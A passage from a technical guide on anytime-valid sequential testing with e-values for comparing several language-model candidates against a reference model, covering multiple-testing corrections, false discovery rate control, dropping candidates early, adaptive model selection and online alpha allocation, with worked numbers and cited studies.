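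E-Bonferroni does not account for a different correlation, the one between the candidates' paired differences. Dunnett's test uses this correlation to allow each candidate a 0.7% chance of error at a single look, instead of 0.5%. If the same allowance were valid for continuous checking, the threshold would fall from 200 to about 140. A would then need about 980 items instead of 1,050, and B about 150 instead of 160.

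The loss can be larger when the candidates are very similar. If the other nine candidates were copies of one tied model, A would effectively have only one competitor, and a threshold of 40 would be enough. E-Bonferroni and e-Holm would still require about 200, so A would need about 320 more items. But if all ten candidates were copies of one better model, e-Holm would lose nothing, because their wealths would reach 20 together and leave no shortfalls to make up.

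To recover the loss in general, the team would need to know how the ten wealths vary together over the whole test. Dunnett's calculation relies on a normal approximation and an assumed correlation, but the betting methods need neither. The team also can't lower the threshold just because such bounds tend to be loose. In one of Khosravi and Huo's simulations, with four tied models answering independently and an alpha of 20%, the method eliminated the true ordering in 18.4% of runs, close to the 20% allowed.

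### Pooling evidence from separate sets of items

Multiplication is valid when each null hypothesis has its own independent data. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) uses it in a closed test for studies that fix the maximum number of observations in advance.

The average of the e-values in a combination is most efficient when only one null hypothesis is false, and the product is most efficient when all of them are. For example, two e-values of 1,000 have an average of 1,000 and a product of a million. But a few true null hypotheses can make the product very small. One e-value of 1,000 multiplied by nine of 0.1 gives one millionth.

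Dubey and Huo avoid having to choose by adding up the e-values, the products of every pair, the products of every three and so on, with weights fixed beforehand. For independent e-values of 50, 12 and 1, the sum of the single values is 63, the pairs add up to 662, and the product of all three is 600. With the paper's default weights, the result is

0.260 × 63 + 0.068 × 662 + 0.018 × 600 ≈ 72,

compared with an average of 21. If all three null hypotheses are true, the expected value of this mixture is still at most 1. When several are false, its logarithm eventually grows in proportion to their number, whereas the logarithm of the average grows only as fast as it would with one.

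Pooling quickly shows that at least one candidate in a combination is better, but it can't replace evidence about an individual hypothesis. In the example, the second e-value is 12, which is too low to pass its own test however large the other two are. Dubey and Huo prove that, with independent data, no method that limits the FWER can reject a particular null hypothesis by a given deadline with higher probability than the best test of that hypothesis alone. At most, pooling can remove the penalty for testing many hypotheses at once.

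Thresholds can also be lower when the deadline is known. Ville's inequality allows for testing that never ends, so its bound includes errors that would occur only after the deadline. It also doesn't account for how far the evidence jumps past the threshold. In simulated cancer trials where one patient's response could multiply the evidence by three or five, Dubey and Huo calculated thresholds 40% to 52% below 1/α. The calculation requires the distribution of the evidence under the null hypothesis. They did not have this distribution for language models, so they kept the threshold at 20 for them.

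For language models, they used the commonsense reasoning benchmark HellaSwag and two pairs of small, older models. They divided the questions into ten groups by type of activity and asked in which groups the larger model was more accurate. They used 161 questions from each group and a betting fraction of 0.25. This problem, with one candidate and ten sets of questions, differs from the team's, which has ten candidates and one set.

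| | GPT-Neo 1.3B against 125M | GPT-2 large against medium |
|---|---|---|
| Average advantage of the larger model | 22.8 points | 9.0 points |
| Groups where pooling found an advantage | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Saving over averaging in showing an advantage in at least one group | 42% | 36% |

For the GPT-2 models, closed testing with averages found an advantage in eight groups, compared with four for e-Bonferroni. The larger model was ahead in all ten groups in the sample, which is when e-Holm's threshold falls furthest. Pooling added only one more group, so most of the improvement over e-Bonferroni came from closed testing with averages. Pooling helped more by showing sooner that there was an advantage in at least one group.

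The team can't multiply its ten e-values in this way because its candidates answer the same items. Dubey and Huo name averaging and e-Bonferroni as the methods that remain valid under any dependence between the e-values. The team could give each candidate its own items, but the reference model would then have to answer all ten sets, so testing every candidate on one more item would take twenty answers instead of eleven. Even if pooling removed the whole penalty for testing ten candidates and cut A's average from 1,050 items to 595, running all ten that long would take about 11,900 answers, compared with 11,550 using shared items and e-Bonferroni.

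## Bounding the share of false winners, and whether a declared winner stays declared

E-Bonferroni and e-Holm limit the chance of even one false winner. A team screening a hundred checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) may not need that much protection. If it sends 20 of them to a longer test and one is no better than the reference model, it has wasted one of the 20 tests. *Always Valid Inference* recommends the false discovery rate (FDR) for cases like this, where someone reviews many experiments to plan further work and the harm depends on the proportion of wrong conclusions.

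The FDR suits a shortlist better than a decision to deploy every winner. It is also a poor guide for picking a single winner, because it is an average over the whole list and doesn't apply to each candidate. Suppose 19 checkpoints are far better than the reference, and a method always declares those 19 to be winners, along with one checkpoint that is only as good as the reference. Its FDR is exactly 5%, although it declares a false winner every time.

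### The e-BH rule

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. Their rule, e-BH, sorts the K candidates from the largest e-value to the smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least

K / (k × α).

It then declares the first k candidates better. The table shows an example with five candidates and an alpha of 0.05.

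| k | k-th largest e-value | e-BH threshold | At or above it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | Yes |
| 2 | 45 | 50 | No |
| 3 | 40 | 33.3 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 25 | No |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 | No |

The largest k that passes is 3, so e-BH declares three candidates better, including the second, which missed its own threshold. E-Bonferroni requires every candidate to reach 100 and declares only the first. E-Holm, whose threshold here is 53.5, also declares only the first.

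*An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (Fischer, Xu and Ramdas, 2024) gives a version of the following short proof that e-BH controls the FDR. If the list has R candidates, each false winner adds 1/R to the share of false winners. A candidate on the list has an e-value E of at least K/(Rα), so 1/R is at most αE/K. The share of false winners is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the tied candidates' e-values. Each of these e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most α times the proportion of candidates that are tied. For the team, with eight of ten candidates tied, this bound is 4%.

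The proof holds no matter how the e-values depend on each other. The team also doesn't have to declare the longest possible list, because, as Ramdas and colleagues note, it may declare any S candidates whose e-values all exceed K/(Sα). But part of a valid list may not be valid by itself. To declare only the third candidate in the example, the team would need an e-value of 100 from that candidate, and its e-value is only 40.

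In the ten-candidate example, e-BH lowers candidate A's threshold from 200 to 100 once B has passed, so A needs about 915 items on average instead of 1,050. In the imagined run of 1,000 items, A's wealth of 22 is still below 100, so e-BH declares only B a winner.

The gain is larger for the hundred checkpoints. If 20 of them are as good as A, the threshold falls to 100 once all 20 have reached that value. The e-Bonferroni threshold is 2,000, which takes about 1,510 items to reach.

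*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (Lee and Ren, 2024) reports that the FDR of e-BH is often much lower than the target, which reduces its power. Closed e-BH, which two groups proposed in 2025, applies closed testing to the FDR and always declares at least as many winners as e-BH. For A, it would lower the threshold from 100 to about 90 and save about 20 items.

### Benjamini–Hochberg with always-valid p-values

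The team can use an always-valid p-value no matter when it stops testing. For a tied candidate, the chance that the p-value is at or below any given level s at that point is at most s. The team can calculate one by dividing 1 by the candidate's highest wealth so far. If A's highest wealth is 22, its always-valid p-value is about 0.045.

Applying Benjamini–Hochberg to such p-values is not always safe when the team can choose when to stop. *Always Valid Inference* gives a counterexample with two candidates. The first is tied with the reference, and its p-value is a random number between 0 and 1 that never changes. The second is better than the reference, and its p-value is 1 at the first look and 0 from the second look on. With an alpha of 0.05, Benjamini–Hochberg declares one candidate a winner if its p-value is 0.025 or below, and both if both p-values are 0.05 or below.

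The team stops at the first look if the tied candidate passes, which happens in 2.5% of runs, and the only winner is then false. Otherwise it continues to the second look, where the better candidate passes and relaxes the threshold for the tied one. In another 2.5% of runs, the tied candidate now passes too, and half the winners are false. The FDR is 2.5% + 1.25% = 3.75%, compared with 2.5% at either look if the team had planned it in advance. (The paper states the rate as 3α/2, or 7.5%, but its own thresholds give 3.75%.)

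This is still below 5%, because only one of the two candidates is tied. With the team's ten candidates, the same approach pushes the FDR above 5%. Suppose the eight tied candidates have independent p-values that never change, while B's p-value drops from 1 to 0 at the second look and A's drops from 1 to 0 at the third. The team stops at the first look where it declares a tied candidate a winner, or at the third look if it never does. The FDR is 4% at each look taken alone, but about 7% under this stopping rule.

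*Always Valid Inference* calls its example somewhat artificial because the stopping rule uses knowledge of which candidate is tied. It also proves that, if the p-values are independent, Benjamini–Hochberg remains valid under some natural stopping rules, such as stopping once a chosen number of candidates have won. But the team's p-values are not independent, and even independence at each look isn't enough in general. *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence* (de Heide, 2026) constructs two p-values that are independent at every fixed look but still give an FDR of 5.06% at a stopping time.

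The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure bounds the expected share of false winners at every stopping time. It divides each Benjamini–Hochberg threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 2.93 for ten candidates.

E-BH doesn't need this correction, even though it applies the Benjamini–Hochberg calculation to 1 divided by each e-value, because e-values meet a stricter requirement than p-values. For example, a random number between 0 and 1 is a valid p-value, but 1 divided by that number has an infinite expected value, so it isn't an e-value.

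### What the team knows when it stops

In stopped e-BH, the team applies e-BH to the candidates' current wealth at every look and stops whenever it likes, for example once the list has five names. Such a stopping rule depends on every candidate's results. As Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, an e-process built from one candidate's results is guaranteed an expected value of at most 1 only at stopping times that depend on those results alone. Stopped e-BH therefore requires each candidate's wealth to remain an e-process given everything the team sees.

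The team's design meets this condition if it draws items independently and runs all eleven models on each item before looking at the results. The models' results on the next item may be related to each other in any way, but together they are independent of all earlier results. The other candidates' earlier results therefore don't help predict whether a tied candidate will win the next item, and the bet on that candidate remains fair. De Heide proves the same for treatments that share a control group, in a model with normally distributed results. A fixed benchmark run in random order also meets the condition, with the offset described earlier, because each remaining item is equally likely to come next.

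The condition fails if one candidate runs ahead of another on the same items. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with coin tosses, which can stand for two tied candidates that always give the same answers. Suppose every item is discordant, the betting fraction is 0.5, and the second candidate is one item ahead. After the first candidate's first item, the team knows from the second candidate's result whether the first will win or lose on the next item. The team waits for that result if it will be a win, and stops if it will be a loss. The first candidate's wealth when the team stops is equally likely to be 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 or 0.5. The average is 1.25, so the stopped wealth is not an e-value.

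This can happen even when the candidates aren't similar, because running any candidate ahead can also reveal the reference model's answer. If the reference got the next item wrong, no candidate can lose on it. In the example where both models are right on 70% of items, with a betting fraction of 0.2, suppose the team goes on to the next item only when the reference got it wrong. That one decision raises a tied candidate's expected wealth from 1 to 1.02. The team can prevent this by counting an item only after every candidate has answered it.

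E-Bonferroni is safe even with such leaks, as long as the team doesn't use them to set the betting fractions. This is because Ville's inequality limits the probability that a tied candidate's wealth ever reaches 200, whatever the team knows when it stops (Choe and Ramdas, 2024, *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*). E-BH and e-Holm rely on limits on an expected value, which can depend on what the team knows when it stops. According to Wang and colleagues, a leak can multiply the FDR limit of e-BH by up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which would raise it from 5% to nearly 15% for ten candidates.

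### Winners that lose their place

Even when stopped e-BH is valid, a declared winner can later lose that status. In the five-candidate example, suppose the third candidate loses the next item while the others tie with the reference. With a betting fraction of 0.2, the third candidate's wealth falls from 40 to 32, just below the threshold of 33.3. The second candidate then drops out too, even though its wealth is still 45, because 45 is enough for a list of three but not for a list of two. This leaves the first candidate as the only declared winner.

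Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, object that a researcher can then regret having collected more data. The team could have declared three winners if it had stopped one item earlier. It can't go back to that list after continuing, because "the look with the longest list" is not a stopping time. The team would have to think carefully about which candidates to test further, since each extra item might remove a winner from its list. Fischer and colleagues argue that withdrawing a winner is worse than declaring one late, because people usually act on a positive result, for example by changing a website, and then have to undo the change.

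The objection is partly about what the FDR guarantee covers. Stopped e-BH limits the expected share of false winners when the team stops, but a team that publishes or acts on its list after every look may want a limit on the highest share the list ever reaches. De Heide shows the difference with an alpha of 0.5 and two candidates, one better than the reference and one tied with it. The first list contains both, so half the winners are false. A coin toss then decides which of the two stays on the next list. The expected share is 0.5 whenever the team stops, but the highest share in a run is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, so it averages 0.75.

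Fischer and colleagues prove that any method with an FDR of at most α at every stopping time keeps the expected highest share at or below

α × (1 + ln(1/α)).

For an alpha of 0.05, this is 20%. To lower it to 5%, the team would have to run e-BH with an alpha of about 0.0087, which would add about 350 items for candidate A. Even then, winners could drop off the list.

### Using the best past value

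If the team used each candidate's highest wealth so far, winners would stay declared, because that maximum can't fall. E-Bonferroni allows this because Ville's inequality already holds at all times simultaneously. A candidate whose wealth has reached 200 stays declared, even if its wealth later drops to 50.

E-BH can exceed its FDR limit if the team uses each candidate's peak wealth instead of its current wealth. Tavyrikov and colleagues simulated two tied candidates whose wealth starts at 10 in a tenth of runs and at zero in the rest, with an alpha of 0.05. At each step, either both halve, or one doubles while the other halves. E-BH needs 40 from one candidate or 20 from both. Because the two never rise together, they can both reach 20 at different times. Applied to the peaks, e-BH had an FDR of about 1.08α, or 5.4%. In the same example, e-Holm also exceeds its 5% limit if the team averages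 peaks instead of current wealth.

An adjuster makes peaks usable by shrinking them. A tied candidate's peak reaches x with probability at most 1/x. An adjuster is an increasing function A that keeps the expected value of A(peak) at or below 1 even when peaks are as high as this allows, which requires

∫₁^∞ A(x)/x² dx ≤ 1.

The result is an e-process that never falls. Choe and Ramdas show that it also remains valid whatever else the team knows, so adjusting repairs the problem of leaked information too. One adjuster is √x − 1. Another, which they use by default, is

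A(x) = (x − 1 − ln x) / (ln x)².

A peak must be about 8,100 to count as 100 after the default adjuster, and about 10,200 with √x − 1. In a simulation with 200 hypotheses, Tavyrikov and colleagues found that both adjusters appreciably reduced power. With unadjusted peaks, the FDR stayed below its limit in that simulation because e-BH is so conservative, but the two-candidate example shows that this is not guaranteed.

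The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure also keeps winners, but needs less evidence to declare them. It can use peaks without adjustment because 1 divided by the peak is an always-valid p-value and the procedure allows any dependence among p-values. De Heide shows that a list built this way never loses a winner and that the limit also applies to the highest share of false winners reached over time.

The table compares the average number of items that candidate A needs under each rule, using the best betting fraction and ignoring the final jump. The first case is the ten-candidate example after B has passed. In the second, A is one of a hundred checkpoints, and the 19 others that are as good as A have already passed.

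| Rule | Can a winner drop off? | Wealth needed, 10 candidates | Items | Wealth needed, 100 checkpoints | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-BH, current wealth | Yes | 100 | 915 | 100 | 915 |
| e-Bonferroni, peaks | No | 200 | 1,050 | 2,000 | 1,510 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, peaks | No | 293 | 1,130 | 519 | 1,240 |
| e-BH, adjusted peaks | No | 8,100 | 1,790 | 8,100 | 1,790 |

With ten candidates, e-Bonferroni needs the fewest items of the rules that never withdraw a winner. It also bounds the chance of any false winner, which is a stronger guarantee than bounding the share of false winners. For the hundred checkpoints, Benjamini–Yekutieli needs about 270 fewer items than e-Bonferroni. If the team will look at the list only once, when testing stops, e-BH on current wealth needs over 300 fewer items than Benjamini–Yekutieli.

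## Dropping candidates early and choosing which models to run next

In the running example, with e-Bonferroni's threshold of 200, candidate B passes after about 160 items on average and candidate A after about 1,050. If all eleven models keep answering until A passes, the team collects about 11,550 answers. B's last 890 answers are unnecessary because it has already passed, and the eight tied candidates account for 8,400 answers, or 73% of the total. The team can avoid collecting many of these answers by dropping candidates one at a time, and even more by using the results so far to choose which models answer the next item.

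### Freezing a dropped candidate's wealth

The team may drop a candidate at any time, for any reason based on the scores it has seen. The candidate's wealth then stays fixed. Dropping a candidate is equivalent to staking zero on every later item, and a stake of zero is a fair bet, so the frozen wealth is still an e-process. Khosravi and Huo prove this for any number of models dropped at different times, both on a fixed benchmark and with an unlimited supply of items.

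Dropping a candidate can't raise the risk of a false winner under e-Bonferroni. A tied candidate has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200 if it stays to the end, and dropping it early can only reduce that chance. The other candidates keep their wealth, and their threshold stays at 200 even when only three remain, because all ten have had a chance to win. The only downside is lower power if the team drops a candidate that would have passed later. E-Holm and e-BH also work with frozen wealth if the team freezes it at its value when the candidate is dropped, not at an earlier peak.

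Bringing a candidate back requires more care. With an unlimited supply of items, it can rejoin on new ones. It shouldn't go back to the items it skipped, because the team has already seen the reference model's answers and could decide to bring the candidate back when the reference did badly. On a fixed benchmark, the bet also needs an offset that depends on every paired difference so far. Khosravi and Huo point out that the candidate would have to answer the skipped items before betting could resume, so skipping them would no longer reduce testing. Their method therefore never brings a model back.

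### Retiring models whose status is clear

Khosravi and Huo stop testing a model once their method has answered the question about it. They tried this on the 395 leaderboard models, asking whether each was in the top three. On MMLU, this took 6.2% of the answers needed for a full evaluation, or an average of about 870 of the 14,042 questions per model. None of the 50 runs contained a false statement.

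The percentage is low because most of the 395 models are far from third place and are dropped almost immediately. Answering the same question for just the 20 highest-scoring models took 31% of a full evaluation of those models, though this required only about a quarter as many answers as the run with all 395. On the other five benchmarks, the run with all 395 models took between 15% and 47% of a full evaluation, and on four of them a few models near third place were still unresolved at the end.

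In a simulation with 20 models, retiring each model as soon as it was clear whether it belonged in the top three took 22% of the testing in a full evaluation. Running all the models until the last one's status was clear took 84%, so most of the saving came from retiring models individually rather than from stopping the whole evaluation early. A full ranking took 90%, because every model had to be distinguished from its neighbours.

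### Giving up on a candidate

A rule that stops testing a candidate only once it is shown to be better or worse than the reference model would save the team very little testing. It would stop testing B after about 160 items, but the eight tied candidates are exactly as good as the reference model, so no amount of testing can show that they are better or worse. To collect fewer answers from them, the team has to stop testing them without reaching a verdict.

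One possible rule is to drop a candidate when its wealth falls to 0.1. With a betting fraction of 0.2, candidate A has at most a 10% chance of ever falling that low. This follows from applying Ville's inequality to 1 divided by A's wealth, whose expected multiplier per item is

0.15/1.2 + 0.10/0.8 + 0.75 = 1.

This quantity therefore behaves like a bettor's wealth in a fair game, so it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. This limit also holds for any candidate that wins at least 60% of its discordant items.

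A tied candidate falls to 0.1 after about 565 items on average, ignoring the final jump, so the eight tied candidates give about 4,500 answers in total instead of 8,400. If B also leaves when it passes, the total for the test falls from 11,550 to about 6,800 in runs where the team keeps A. The rule also ensures that the test ends, because every candidate eventually passes or drops out.

Unlike the upper threshold in Wald's test, the team's threshold of 200 doesn't depend on stopping at the lower threshold. The team can therefore make exceptions, for example by keeping a candidate with low wealth because it would be much cheaper to run.

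### Betting against whole answers

*Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, by Qi Kuang and Yin Xia, replaces bets on pairs of models with bets against whole answers. Their method, PACE, is unrelated to ZayxShawn's method of the same name. It can find the best K models, or decide whether a target model chosen in advance is among them.

To find the best K models, PACE starts with every possible set of K. For each set, it bets against the hypothesis that every model in the set is at least as good as every model outside it. Before each item, it finds the smallest change to the models' average scores so far, measured by the sum of squares, that would make them consistent with this hypothesis. The size of each model's change determines its weight in the bet.

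Suppose three models have averages of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.40, and the hypothesis is that the third is the best. The smallest change moves all three to 0.65, so the first falls by 0.15, the second falls by 0.10, and the third rises by 0.25. Dividing these changes by 0.25 gives the bet on the next item:

0.6 × first score + 0.4 × second score − third score.

If the third model is the best, this difference cannot be positive on average, whatever the weights. The bet is therefore fair or unfavorable as long as the method fixes the weights before running the item. The weights on each side add up to one, so any effect of the item's difficulty that all three models share cancels out, as in a paired difference.

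PACE also learns the betting fraction from past items, smoothing it with half an imaginary win and half an imaginary loss and capping it at one half. When a bettor's wealth reaches 1/α, the method eliminates the corresponding set. The last remaining set is the answer.

#### Why there is no correction for the number of sets

PACE can return a wrong set only after eliminating the right one, and the bettor against the right set has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A threshold of 20 is therefore enough for any number of sets. The team does need to correct for its ten null hypotheses, because it wants a separate verdict on each candidate.

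#### The reference model as the target

The team can also make the reference model the target and set K to 1. PACE then tests whether the reference is the best of the eleven models, counting a tie for first as best. It returns IN if so and OUT if not.

To return IN, PACE must reject, for each of the ten candidates, the hypothesis that the candidate is at least as good as the reference. If a candidate is better than the reference, its hypothesis is true, so PACE can wrongly return IN only by rejecting a true hypothesis. To return OUT, PACE must reject the single hypothesis that no candidate is better than the reference. With a threshold of 20 for every hypothesis, PACE therefore has at most a 5% chance of returning the wrong answer, whichever answer is correct.

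OUT means that at least one candidate beats the reference. The team could also reach this conclusion by averaging the ten candidates' wealths, but PACE combines their scores instead, which can be faster. In the running example, the true scores would fit the hypothesis that no candidate beats the reference if B were lowered by 7.5 percentage points and the reference raised by 7.5. A is only 5 points above the original reference, so it would already be below the raised one and wouldn't need to change. PACE therefore bets only on B once the averages are accurate enough. With the best fraction, B would reach a wealth of 20 after about 90 items, while the average of the ten wealths would take about 160. PACE would need somewhat more than 90 because it has to learn both the weights and the fraction.

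However, OUT's guarantee covers only the claim that some candidate beats the reference. The weights suggest that this candidate is B, but to declare B better than the reference, the team still needs a separate test of B, such as e-Bonferroni with its threshold of 200. The team also can't conclude anything about A from OUT.

If the best candidate only ties with the reference, the test will usually never end. Kuang and Xia prove that any method that limits its error rate to α when there is a real gap has at most a 2α chance of ever stopping when there is no gap. With the team's α of 5%, that chance is at most 10%.

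### Choosing which models answer each item

PACE can also choose which models answer each item. To find the best K models, it first picks the K with the highest averages so far. It then compares this set with every set it has not yet eliminated, and runs only the models that are in some of these sets but not all. For example, if the only remaining doubt about the top three is which of two models takes third place, only those two answer the next item.

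A model can look clearly good or bad by luck, and skipping it from then on would leave its average wrong. To correct such mistakes, PACE runs every model on item t with probability 1/√t, or about one item in ten around item 100 and one in fifty around item 2,500. It resumes testing a skipped model if the new results make its place uncertain. The bets remain fair because each choice of models uses only earlier results and each item is drawn independently.

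PACE runs the target on every item. It also runs the other models whose scores affect the current bets, and those that could still matter given the uncertainty in their averages. It estimates the difference between the target and another model only from items both have answered, so that neither benefits from having had easier items.

Kuang and Xia tested 15 models from across the leaderboard on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems. The table shows how many answers each method needed on average to find the top five.

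| Method | All models answer every item | Fewer models as testing continues |
|---|---|---|
| Khosravi and Huo's method | 9,270 | 2,451 |
| PACE | 4,950 | 1,576 |

Most of the saving comes from running fewer models. PACE's way of betting saves a further 36% compared with Khosravi and Huo's method with retirement. Across six benchmarks, the range was 35% to 38% for finding the top five and 46% to 68% for deciding whether one target was in the top five.

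A narrow question can take far fewer answers to settle than a broad one. In a simulation with 12 models, the third and fourth differed by half a percentage point. Finding the top three took about 183,000 answers on average, almost all of them needed to separate these two models. Deciding whether the first or the tenth model was in the top three took only about 450. Similarly, the team doesn't need to determine which of two close candidates is better if both clearly beat the reference. Comparing a candidate with the reference still takes many answers when those two are close.

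These experiments draw questions with replacement, treating a benchmark as a sample from an unlimited supply. A team that cares only about the benchmark itself can then end up running far more questions than it needs. Among the 20 strongest models on HellaSwag, the fifth and sixth differed by six questions out of 10,042. Running every model on every question once would settle their order on that benchmark, but PACE needed 2.14 million questions on average. Khosravi and Huo's method needed 4.04 million with PACE's rule for choosing the betting fraction. With its default fractions, it hadn't finished after 10 million questions in 97 of 100 runs.

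PACE also needs a bettor for every possible set of top models, so finding the top five of 15 models requires 3,003 bettors. The team's question about the reference model requires only eleven.

### Reassigning alpha after each verdict

In robotics, each test item is a physical trial, so choosing the right trial matters more. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks robot policies, the programs that control a robot's actions. It combines a rule for choosing which policy to run next with a way to reuse the error allowance of comparisons already settled.

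The analyst first gives each comparison between two policies a share of alpha. When a comparison passes its threshold, its share goes to the remaining comparisons in proportions fixed before the first trial. If the shares and proportions are all equal, this is Holm's correction. The analyst can also use simulations or earlier trials to give larger shares to comparisons that look easy, so that they finish sooner and their shares can be reassigned.

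With equal shares, the team gains about as little from this as from e-Holm, because A's threshold falls only from 200 to 180 once B has passed. The team could instead rank the candidates beforehand and give all of alpha to the first. If it ranks B first and A second, each needs a wealth of only 20, which takes about 90 items for B and 595 for A. But if it ranks a tied candidate first, it will probably never declare any winner.

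Badithela and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. When their method followed a strict order, it sometimes got stuck on a difficult comparison and settled fewer pairs overall. Softer weights avoided this but also reduced the benefit of the prior information. On a towel-folding task with good predictions from a simulated environment, the weighted version needed 195 trials, compared with 204 for the version with equal shares.

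AnyRank chooses the next policy at random, favouring policies that have completed fewer trials than their opponent in an undecided comparison, especially one with a large share of alpha. It favours these policies because a comparison can use only as many trials as its less-tested policy has completed. These choices do not invalidate the test because the p-values for each comparison are valid at any stopping time. AnyRank uses a copy of the shares to guide its choices, then applies the formal test once to the final p-values, starting from the original shares.

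The reported saving of up to 50% is relative to a sequential Bonferroni correction, in a comparison of four policies that used earlier trials as prior information. Savings in simulations were smaller. The table shows results with an alpha of 0.10 and a limit of 5,000 trials per policy.

| Policies | Trials with AnyRank | Trials with Bonferroni | Pairs decided by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,554 | 1,683 | 10 of 10 |
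| 10 | 3,259 | 5,191 | 45 of 45 |
| 15 | 38,000 | over 42,000 | 102 of 105 |
| 20 | 57,000 | over 63,000 | 185 of 190 |

With 15 or 20 policies, the few pairs that neither method could separate used most of the trials. AnyRank also assumes that no two policies are exactly equal, so it doesn't correct for a possible error in either direction. This could matter in a full ranking of the team's models, nine of which are exactly equal, but it doesn't affect the team's ten one-sided comparisons with the reference.

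### Rankings from human preferences

The same ideas apply when people judge which of two answers is better. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents SERPANT, a method that builds an e-process for each comparison from these preferences and limits the FWER at every look. It uses past results to choose the next pair in a tournament, so that human judges spend their time on models that are hard to tell apart. Khosravi and Huo describe SERPANT as applying e-Bonferroni to every ordered pair and then adding the conclusions that follow logically, so if X beats Y and Y beats Z, it concludes that X beats Z.

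That last step can fail with human preferences. People may usually prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, for instance because they value different qualities in different pairs. Khosravi and Huo exclude preference data from their method for this reason, since average scores on shared items can't form such a cycle. A team that only needs to know which candidates people prefer to the reference model can avoid the problem by comparing each of the ten candidates with it directly.

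*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* uses an ordinary sorting algorithm to choose which pairs of models to compare. For each pair, two bettors bet in opposite directions on which model is better until one reaches the threshold. With a suitable algorithm, sorting eleven models requires comparing at most 26 of the 55 possible pairs. The method also predicts which prompts will produce a clear human preference, chooses those, and adjusts the bets so that this selection doesn't favour either model. In experiments, it produced good rankings with about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget.

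Each comparison in the sort has its own error limit, which the method sets by weighing the quality of the ranking against the amount of testing. This guarantee is weaker than those of AnyRank and SERPANT, which limit the chance of an error anywhere in the ranking. A sort can also stall on two equal models, because neither bettor tends to win. The team doesn't need most of the sorting. Quicksort, a common sorting algorithm, starts by comparing every other item with one chosen item. If that item is the reference model, the team has its answer after these first ten comparisons.

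### Keeping every model that may be the best

Sequential model confidence sets, developed by Sebastian Arnold and colleagues, track which models may still be the best. The set starts with all the models and shrinks as evidence shows that some are not the best. According to Khosravi and Huo, the method averages e-processes and applies closed testing to the subsets of models, but does not cover ranks below the first.

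In the running example, such a set would eventually contain only B. It would exclude A because B is better, even though A also beats the reference. That may suit a team with room for just one model, but a team that wants every improvement would miss A. A model leaves a confidence set because there is strong evidence that another model is better, whereas the team drops a candidate under its wealth rule only because the candidate looks unlikely to pass.

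### When the budget is fixed

Some teams can't keep testing until the evidence is strong enough. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026) report in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* that a single evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost up to $2,829. They study how to find the best model with a fixed number of model calls. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts.

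A method called PULSE always runs the model that could plausibly have the highest true score, given its average so far and the uncertainty around it. It also uses patterns across models and questions to predict the answers it hasn't collected, then uses real answers to correct the bias in those predictions. In tests with about 2,200 models, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E, a standard bandit method, to find the best model in 95% of runs.

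That 95% is a success rate measured on benchmarks where the researchers already knew the best model. The team can't guarantee a success rate in advance, because with a fixed budget the chance of success depends on the gaps between the models, which the team doesn't know. PULSE names a winner when the budget runs out, even if the top two models are almost equal. E-Bonferroni limits the risk of a false winner to 5% whatever the gaps are, but it may not have declared a winner by the time the budget runs out.

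Other bandit methods do limit the error rate and keep testing until they reach a conclusion. Kuang and Xia compared several of them with PACE and found that they needed far more model answers when the models tended to get the same items wrong. On GSM8K, PACE used about 90% fewer answers than two of them. These methods estimate each model's score separately, so they lose the benefit of pairing. The team can choose its next model adaptively and keep that benefit if it runs the reference model and every remaining candidate on the same item.

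## Candidates that arrive later, and a reference that is replaced

So far, the team has had all ten candidates from the start. During development, however, new checkpoints keep arriving, nobody knows how many there will be, and a winner usually becomes the next reference model. E-Bonferroni's threshold of K/α then has no fixed value, because K keeps growing.

### Dividing alpha over an unlimited series

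The team can still keep the FWER at 5% by giving each new candidate a smaller share of alpha, so that the shares never add up to more than 5%. A common choice makes them proportional to 1/k², where k is the candidate's place in the series. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the k-th candidate gets

6α / (π²k²),

and its wealth must reach about 33k². The table uses the best betting fractions and ignores the final jump.

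| Place in the series | Share of alpha | Threshold | Items for a candidate like A | Items for a candidate like B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 33 | 695 | 105 |
| 10th | 0.03% | 3,290 | 1,610 | 245 |
| 100th | 0.0003% | 329,000 | 2,520 | 380 |

If the team had known there would be exactly ten candidates, A would have needed 1,050 items wherever it came in the order. With exactly a hundred, it would have needed 1,510. Not knowing the number therefore adds about 560 items for the tenth candidate and 1,010 for the hundredth. Other shares also work if the team fixes them in advance. For example, shares of 1/[k(k + 1)] add up to exactly one and give thresholds of 40, 2,200 and 202,000 for the first, tenth and hundredth candidates.

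Replacing the reference model creates new null hypotheses. Suppose B wins after 160 items and becomes the reference. A's wealth up to that point is evidence that A beats the old reference, not that it beats B. To compare A with B, the team must start a new bet with a wealth of 1 and a new share of alpha. Doing this for all nine remaining candidates would use nine more shares, so the team may prefer to finish the current batch before changing the reference.

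On new items, it doesn't matter that B became the reference partly by luck. The new bet is fair whatever happened earlier, so the k-th comparison still has at most its share of the risk. So with 95% probability, every replacement in the series is a real improvement.

### Why online closed testing leads to e-values

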